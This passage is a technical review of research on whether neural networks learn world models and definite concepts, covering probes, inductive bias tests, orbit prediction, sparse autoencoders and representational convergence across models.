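A linear probe could almost always read the taxi's location from the model trained on random walks. But in half of the cases where two routes led to the same place, the model accepted different continuations after each, so its behavior depended on the taxi's route as well as its location. The same model scored 100% on a test that compared only the next turn.

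The distinction scores are harder to interpret for the models trained on shortest routes. These models should give little probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, but the test counts this against them. The compression scores do not have this problem, because they compare a model's predictions only with each other.

Low compression went along with fragile navigation. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with other legal turns, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 69% of the time, down from 99%. The model trained on random walks still reached the destination 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of the turns. But the map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to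 the real one, so such errors do not explain these flaws.

Some of the failure came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained an ordinary transformer on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Compression rose to 0.65, and 85% of routes remained valid with detours at three quarters of the turns. They explain that more training might never bring compression to 1 because a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it never has to condense the route into a location.

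Teoh and colleagues created that pressure by adding a second training target, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next activation from its current activation and the next token. They prove that if a model meets both targets perfectly, its activation contains everything from the history that is needed to predict the future. In practice, compression rose to 0.71 and the success rate with detours rose to 95%.

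Longer training did not help with shortest routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on those routes for 30 passes, and compression was still only 0.108. Their best alternative training method raised it to 0.143, although a linear probe could read the intersection 97% of the time.

The choice of training data had an even larger effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT, which perform about equally well on next-move prediction and board probes. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When they replaced a tenth of the moves with other legal ones, the random-game version still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship version completed only 5%.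 Skilled players and efficient drivers visit only a small part of the states that the rules allow, so training on their games and routes may do little to make a network learn rules that hold everywhere.

### Testing a network on new tasks

A person who understands a domain can use that knowledge for new tasks after seeing only a few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test networks for this ability with an *inductive bias probe*. A system's inductive bias is its tendency to infer some patterns rather than others when the data fit many. Despite its name, the probe does not read activations. It works as follows:

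1. Give every state of the domain a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 sequences and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, that is, continue its training on them.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat all this with 100 different datasets.

If a sequence leads to a state that was not among the examples, no single prediction is correct. But a network that extrapolates from the state will give two sequences the same prediction whenever they lead to the same state, and will often give different predictions when they do not. Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) the fine-tuned network's prediction for it. The two scores are

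R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where P is the proportion over all datasets and pairs of sequences. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. A network that always predicted 1 would respect states perfectly but fail to distinguish any, so both scores are necessary. Random labels for two different states agree half of the time, so even a perfect network would have a D-IB of only about 0.5. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

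They applied the probe to Othello and to a simpler world in which an object moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of five positions. The table compares a transformer first trained to predict next moves with one that started the new tasks from random weights.

| Transformer | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
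| trained on next moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

The trained transformer's top prediction in Othello was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it treated identical boards no more alike than a transformer with random weights did, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

### Grouping states by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks group together states that have the same legal next moves. On the line of five positions, moving left is illegal at position 1, moving right is illegal at position 5, and every move is legal at positions 2, 3 and 4. A network can therefore name a legal move by distinguishing only three groups of positions, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. If it carried these groups over to new tasks, it would tend to give positions 2 and 3 the same label even when their labels should differ.

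To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The trained transformer scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, with 0.626 against 0.710 on the line and 0.458 against 0.625 in Othello. Four other kinds of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, it often produced a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves.

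The networks must retain more than the grouping. Two steps left are legal from position 3 but not from position 2. A network that tracked only the group could not predict this difference, yet all the networks' top predictions on the line were legal. A transformer can count the earlier moves again at every step, whereas a recurrent network has to keep the position in its memory. This may be why the best recurrent network scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the line, while the transformer had the lowest scores of the five trained networks.

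### Whether the scores predict success on ordinary tasks

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three ordinary questions about the board, such as which color has more discs. The transformer trained on Othello games answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, and it also did better on the other two. Training on Othello games helped with new tasks that depend on the board, though the probe's scores had suggested the opposite.

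The paper combines the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports that networks with better ratios do better on the three questions. But it gives the correlations without their signs. If we recalculate them from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. An untrained recurrent network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of the strongest correlation, but all three remain negative without it.

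One likely reason is that the probe's labels are random. Two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels, whereas a question like which color has more discs usually has the same answer for both. A network that represents each square by its own direction will tend to make similar predictions for similar boards. This lowers its D-IB but helps with most questions people would ask about a board, so a low D-IB is weak evidence that a network lacks a model of the board. The unchanged R-IB is more troubling, since every task that depends only on the board requires the same answer for the same board.

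### A model that predicts orbits but not forces

The probe is best known for its results on planetary motion. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law for the force between two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law also covers motions that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as the tides.

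Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on small tasks whose answers were linear functions of a system's masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These quantities make up the system's state, which determines all its later motion in Newton's theory. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

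They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Given the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the strengths of the predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

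F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

When a simple nearest-neighbor method received the true masses, positions and velocities, its predictions led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five formulas show that the predictions fit no common simple law, without establishing that the network contains five laws. The nearest-neighbor method also had an advantage over the transformer because it received each planet's mass directly. The transformer could hardly infer the mass from the positions, since a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The researchers tried to compensate by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The missing mass cannot explain the transformer's failure in our own solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest force on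 each planet was 1.

### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the setup had made Newton's law hard to learn. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The token embeddings started out random, so at first nothing marked neighboring bins as close together. After training, a linear probe recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that without accurate positions, a network cannot work out distances and therefore cannot work out forces. But the model could not have predicted orbits so well without accurate positions in some form, and they accept that it may store them non-linearly.

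In a simpler version of the problem, fewer bins or more data gave a better map. The shortfall, 1 − R², was proportional to the number of bins to the power 1.33 and inversely proportional to the number of training tokens to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore made the shortfall about 2.5 times as large.

The alternative to dividing the coordinates into bins was to use them as continuous numbers. At first this made predictions unstable, because small errors grew from step to step until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins did.

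Even then, the kind of physics that the network represented depended on how many earlier positions it could see. For short time steps, Newton's laws give roughly

next position = current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only the last two positions can get everything it needs directly from them except the acceleration, which it has to compute from the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity.

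| Positions visible | Force, R² | Shape and orientation of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. The simulation in the original experiment also left out the gravitational pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and the task did not reward a network for representing forces.

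The reply weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn Newton's physics, but it does not show that a transformer has learned to apply it to new problems. Liu and colleagues measured what linear probes could read from the networks' activations, not how the networks adapted to new tasks. All their orbits had the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. They also chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) goes further by training planetary models to predict force, energy and angular momentum alongside the next token. If this works, the activations will contain quantities that the researchers chose.

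Going by the long-context results, the network's ontology would be Kepler's, with orbits represented as ellipses. An ellipse is a real, compact structure that lets the network predict orbits it has never seen. But predictions based on an ellipse would fail for a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through an orbit. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on which new situations we mean.

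### Simulators that drift from the world

Agents that control a robot or a simulated body often contain a network built to predict the effects of their actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call such a network faithful if it meets two conditions. Its activation must determine the full state of the environment, and predicting the next activation must give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding it. The second condition resembles the two matching routes in Li and colleagues' definition of a world model, but adds a step in time.

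They tested three such systems, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. None solved its task by faithfully modeling the environment. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts that TD-MPC2 had learned for the task itself and planned with its predictions alone, performance from camera images dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, because those parts had been compensating for the bad predictions.

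Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also show why probes would miss this problem. They took a perfect simulator and added noise only to its predictions of what happens next. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the system's performance fell. So a network can represent the objects in a domain accurately and still model the laws that govern them incorrectly.

### Whether small models tell us about large ones

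Most of these networks were trained from scratch on a single domain. They show that a network can predict the next token accurately without learning general laws, even after training on billions of tokens. The results are weaker evidence about large language models, which train on varied text that includes physics textbooks. For those models, whether they apply the laws of a situation consistently matters more than whether they contain Newton's law.

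Early tests on large models gave mixed results. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about which of three people sat in which seat, but its compression score was only 0.21. It often gave different answers about what could follow from two sets of clues that allowed the same seatings. In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions over time and ten force values, and mostly did badly at filling in the remaining force values. But the prompt didn't label the values as forces, so the models may have failed because they didn't identify the quantity.

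*Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the complete final state of a small discrete world from its initial state and a list of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64. A model that processed each event correctly 97% of the time would also be right about 13% of the time after 64 events. Every model sometimes gave the right state late in a history after getting an earlier state wrong. Both facts suggest that the failures came more from slips in applying the rules than from having the wrong rules, although later events may also have erased some of the errors.

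Invented laws test more directly whether a model can reason from the laws of a particular world. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described three worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the first, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics. The models had to infer the rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely and predict new cases. They passed all stages in 6 of 15 runs in each of the first two worlds, and in none of the 15 runs in Decay World.

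In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with a relation from ordinary physics. When they reviewed their own work, they missed the error in at least two thirds of the runs that contained one. Unlike the orbit model, which applied no recognizable law to forces, the large models applied real laws in a world where those laws did not hold. This suggests that they can carry a physical relation over to unfamiliar situations, but have trouble setting it aside.

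Such tests do not show where a model stores the state or laws of a world. A large language model can write out intermediate steps and read them back, so some of the state may be in its text instead of its activations.

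## Whether a network has one definite set of concepts, and whether networks share it

Most of the experiments so far began with a concept that the researchers had chosen, such as latitude, gender or the owner of a disc. A probe can detect only concepts that someone has already named, and the first probes of Othello-GPT were trained to detect black and white when the network used "mine" and "yours". The fifth premise of the ontology argument is that there is a fact about which concepts a network has. One way to test this is to extract a list of concepts from the activations alone, using an algorithm, and check whether different runs produce the same list.

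### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. It has two parts. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

strengths = ReLU(W × x + b).

Each row of W works like a probe for one entry, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a fixed vector. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

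(squared distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The second term is the sparsity penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer strengths active but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The directions have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, where the experimenter chooses k.

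Suppose the dictionary has two entries, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The encoder uses the same two vectors, each with a bias of −0.5, the decoder adds no fixed vector, and λ is 0.1. For the activation (3, 0.4), the first strength is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The second is 0 because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so the autoencoder drops the 0.4 as if it were noise. The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. The penalty is 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, so the loss is 0.66.

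Researchers train the autoencoder without specifying which concepts it should learn. They work out afterwards what an entry represents by reading the texts that activate it, or by having a language model do this.

### Dictionaries that disagree

The experimenter still chooses the dictionary's length. Some researchers hoped that a long enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any length gives a unique, complete list of indivisible features. They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2.

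Longer dictionaries often divide an entry into finer ones. In an earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite, one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into entries for letters, digits and encoded text. This splitting would be harmless if it only added levels of detail.

But short dictionaries also leave things out. Leask and colleagues inserted entries from a longer dictionary into a shorter one. Entries that improved the reconstruction had added information, while those that made it worse mostly duplicated existing ones. Entries without a close match in the shorter dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-shortest dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the shortest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

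Long dictionaries have the opposite problem, because combining features can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose blue is (1, 0), square is (0, 1), and every blue square produces the activation (1, 1). Separate entries for blue and square reconstruct this activation with strengths of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single "blue square" entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it with a strength of 1.41, so its penalty is lower. With three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of the nine combinations needs only one active entry per input, while a dictionary of the six basic features needs two.

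To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a dictionary of 49,152 directions. It approximated each direction as a sum of about four from a smaller list of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may also contain information specific to him, which the network would need to distinguish him from other famous German scientists.

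Another difficulty is absorption, in which a general entry stops responding in cases that a more specific entry covers. For example, an entry for words beginning with "a" may not respond to most words beginning with "ab" because those words have a separate entry. An ontology with the same fault would have a kind called "animal" that excluded dogs and cats.

Goodfire describes a case in which a sparse autoencoder's list of entries doesn't show what they have in common. In a language model, words that rhyme or nearly rhyme with "-ore" lie along a curve, from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder reconstructed this curve with 23 entries. Their automatic labels included words beginning with "Hor", human evolutionary history, right triangles and the boundaries between HTML tags. None of the labels mentioned rhyme. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable for breaking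 down a model at scale.

### The best case for a definite list

Dictionaries can differ even when the only difference in their training is the random starting weights. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a definite list may nevertheless lie behind them. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of features from a list of M, with at most K active at once and no negative strengths. The directions must be different enough for the strengths to be recoverable. The inputs must also be rich, which means that every combination of K features occurs, in strengths that vary freely. They then prove three things about any other list that describes the same activations exactly and has recoverable strengths:

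- It cannot make do with fewer than K active features on every input.
- If it has fewer than M features, some input needs at least 2K of them.
- If it has the same M and K, it is the same list in a different order.

The argument depends largely on the assumption of richness, which rules out the "blue square" dictionary. Two units of blue with one of square point in a different direction from one unit of blue with two of square, so a single entry cannot match both. If colors and shapes are only present or absent, without varying in amount, the assumption fails, and the nine combinations describe every colored shape exactly.

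Nested categories also break the assumption, since any text about a dog is also about an animal. Peng and colleagues show that the directions are then not unique. We can subtract some of the animal direction from the dog direction and compensate by increasing the strength of "animal" whenever a dog is present. The sum stays the same, and each feature is active on the same inputs as before. For nested categories, then, the theory can at best determine which things belong to a category, but not the category's exact direction.

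Real dictionaries have too few entries to hold every feature, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. A second theorem shows that such a dictionary will still contain the most common features if it allows the right number of active entries, its error is close to the minimum, and no two features always occur together. The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the guaranteed number of features grows only with the square root of the number of dictionary entries. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

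This theorem makes the theory testable, because longer dictionaries should keep the common entries of shorter ones. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in all five longer dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, the share was usually zero and never above 15%.

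The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting and absorption will return in longer dictionaries. The table shows how often the best entry for words beginning with "a" responded to words with each of four beginnings.

| Entries in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

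Peng and colleagues explain the dip with an example about pets. A dictionary with room for one entry learns a mixture that responds to all pets. One with room for two learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and neither entry responds to every pet. One with room for three can learn pet, dog and cat separately. But the dip in the "a" entries disappeared when the researchers let the shorter dictionaries use as many active entries as the longest ones. The limit on active entries may therefore cause more of the splitting than the dictionary's length does.

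This could explain the composite Einstein entry, since its dictionary had only about 42 active entries on average, compared with 128 in the longest dictionaries of Peng and colleagues. If the number of active entries is set too low, basic features merge into combinations. But nobody knows the correct number for a real network, and the experimenter has no independent list of features to check the result against.

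The tests are good evidence that dictionaries share many entries, but the theory's claim is stronger. A match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, so two matched entries could point up to 46 degrees apart, although matches that close are practically impossible by chance in thousands of dimensions. Frequent topics in the text might also produce stable entries, even if a network's activations are not sums of atomic features. The researchers tested only embedding models and suggest testing the residual stream next.

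They also argue that curves do not contradict the theory, because features that tend to be active together can form a curve. Small sets of entries reproduced curves for dates and colors. The 23 entries on the rhyme curve could therefore belong to a correct list, but an ontology would also have to include the order of the sounds, which is a relation among the entries.

### Which differences between representations matter

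Two descriptions of a network may differ only in their coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies which transformations leave the representation the same. The more transformations we allow, the fewer quantities can count as properties of the representation.

An affine transformation multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix and adds a fixed vector. It preserves the rank of a set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary, but it can change the cosine between two directions. Our earlier change of coordinates reduced the cosine between the cat and happiness vectors from 0.71 to 0, though the two vectors still spanned a plane. To preserve all cosines, we have to restrict the matrix to rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling.

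The network's architecture can force us to allow more changes of coordinates. An attention head compares two positions in a text by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. In the basic design, as with context and unembedding vectors, we can change the coordinates of both without changing any dot product. This can change the angle between two keys without affecting the model's output, so that angle is not a property of what the model computes. The change does not affect the residual stream, where angles may still be meaningful.

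A sparse autoencoder also depends on such choices. If we apply an affine transformation to the activations, we can adjust the autoencoder's weights to keep every feature's strength the same, but the squared error generally changes unless the transformation preserves distances. Training a new autoencoder in stretched coordinates could therefore produce a different dictionary. This problem doesn't arise when an activation is an exact sum of features, because multiplying the transformed directions by the same strengths gives the transformed activation.

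One could object that training produces one particular network, and that its angles are facts about that network even if other networks could compute the same function. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this but argues that researchers must show that the angles recur across training runs before drawing a more general conclusion.

### Whether different networks converge

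If separately trained networks learn the same concepts, those concepts are less likely to be accidents of one training run. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Vectors from networks of different widths can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network represents as similar. For each input, they find the nearest neighbors in each network and calculate the share that the two networks have in common. If three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both networks, its score is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another.

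Huh and colleagues then compared how vision models represent pictures from Wikipedia with how language models represent the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the better it aligned with the vision models. But the scores reached only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten neighbors were shared. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so the agreement is real but small. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

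Their theoretical argument imagines a world of separate events, each of which corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one text. Some networks learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the dot product of two observations in such a network approaches, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Replacing every picture with its text does not change these probabilities, so a vision network and a language network of this kind end up with the same dot products. These dot products form a table of which events occur together. The table resembles the word association scores that put the months in a circle, and it need not contain the laws that produce the events. Real captions also omit much of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".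 But more detailed captions improved the alignment, as one would expect from the argument.

Some of the measured convergence came from the measuring method. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common scores rise with a network's width even for unrelated representations. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions among the pictures many times and recorded the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

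(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if this is negative.

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 thus becomes 0.14. The next table shows how strongly language models' alignment with vision models correlated with their ability, before and after the correction.

| What the score compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| all similarities between inputs (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| positions after the best alignment (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
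| nearest neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbors, but find little evidence that they converge on distances or overall layout. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for taking the maximum score over layers can remove the global trend, so whether networks converge globally remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the similarity scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Shared neighbors are evidence that networks group similar things together, but not that their ontologies contain the same kinds or relations.

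Whether two networks count as sharing concepts also depends on which transformations we allow between their activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish two networks if each has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs and its activations are linearly independent. Any two such networks would then trivially count as converging. If we required equal distances between activations instead, networks of different designs would hardly ever qualify.

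With sparse autoencoders, researchers can compare networks one concept at a time. Peng and colleagues matched entries between their longest dictionaries for the two embedding models by how similarly the entries responded to texts. About 11,000 of the 131,072 entries (8%) matched with a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. The two models therefore share thousands of specific concepts, such as mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, but most entries have no close counterpart. Peng and colleagues suggest that larger models may be learning more and more of one common list. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) similarly assumes that networks recover hidden variables behind the data, only a few of which are active at a time.

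### What equal predictions guarantee

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter reason to expect agreement. It proves that if two language models assign the same probability to every next token after every text, an invertible linear map relates the parts of their last-layer vectors that affect the predictions. The models can still have different widths and different internal vectors.

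Some linear properties therefore hold in all of these models or in none. One is that a linear map takes the vector for a text to the vector for the same text followed by a question, at least in the part that affects the answer. Another is that a linear probe on the text's vector can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" Such a property must depend only on the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. The other parts can differ arbitrarily between models, so a probe that uses them could work in one model and fail in another.

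An example with parallel word differences shows why this condition matters. Suppose the third entry of every context vector is zero. In one model, king minus queen is (1, 0, 0) and man minus woman is (2, 0, 0). In another, the differences are (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3). The third entry never affects a dot product with a context vector, so the two models make identical predictions, but the cosine between the differences is 1 in the first model and −0.71 in the second. The differences are parallel in both models only if we ignore the third entry.

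Researchers nevertheless find parallel differences in the full vectors of many models. Marconato and colleagues infer that something besides the predictions must favor them, such as the training algorithm, the architecture or a width that leaves no unused dimensions. Their theorem requires exactly equal predictions and a shared vocabulary, which separately trained models do not have. It does not limit how far the representations may differ when predictions are only close, and it does not cover the middle layers.

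### Agreement is not correctness

The all-or-none theorem also applies to models whose predictions are false, so two models that had learned exactly the same mistakes would share the same linear properties. Agreement between networks can show that a representation is not peculiar to one of them, but it does not show that the representation fits the world.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that text and image models align but objects to the Platonic explanation. It argues that events in the world and their probabilities are not representations, so a network's representations cannot converge to them. Huh and colleagues could answer that networks converge to an accurate model of those probabilities,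 but they would then need separate evidence that the model is accurate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also rejects the inference from similar representations to a single underlying reality, because similarity does not determine what the representations are about.

Agreement between networks trained on much the same web pages does not confirm that those pages are accurate. Peng and colleagues cite studies in which larger models gave more similar outputs than their greater accuracy could explain, as we would expect if they also shared errors. Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence, since a photograph does not contain the caption writer's mistakes. But people choose what to photograph and describe, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may also steer their models towards human ways of representing things.

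Two networks can also represent the same facts correctly with different concepts. For example, two Othello networks could both record whose turn it is, while one records the color of each disc and the other records whether each disc is "mine" or "yours". Each network's record determines the other's, but no linear map converts one into the other. Editing the networks' activations, as in the experiments on Othello-GPT, could reveal which categories each one used to choose its moves, but comparing the two networks would not.
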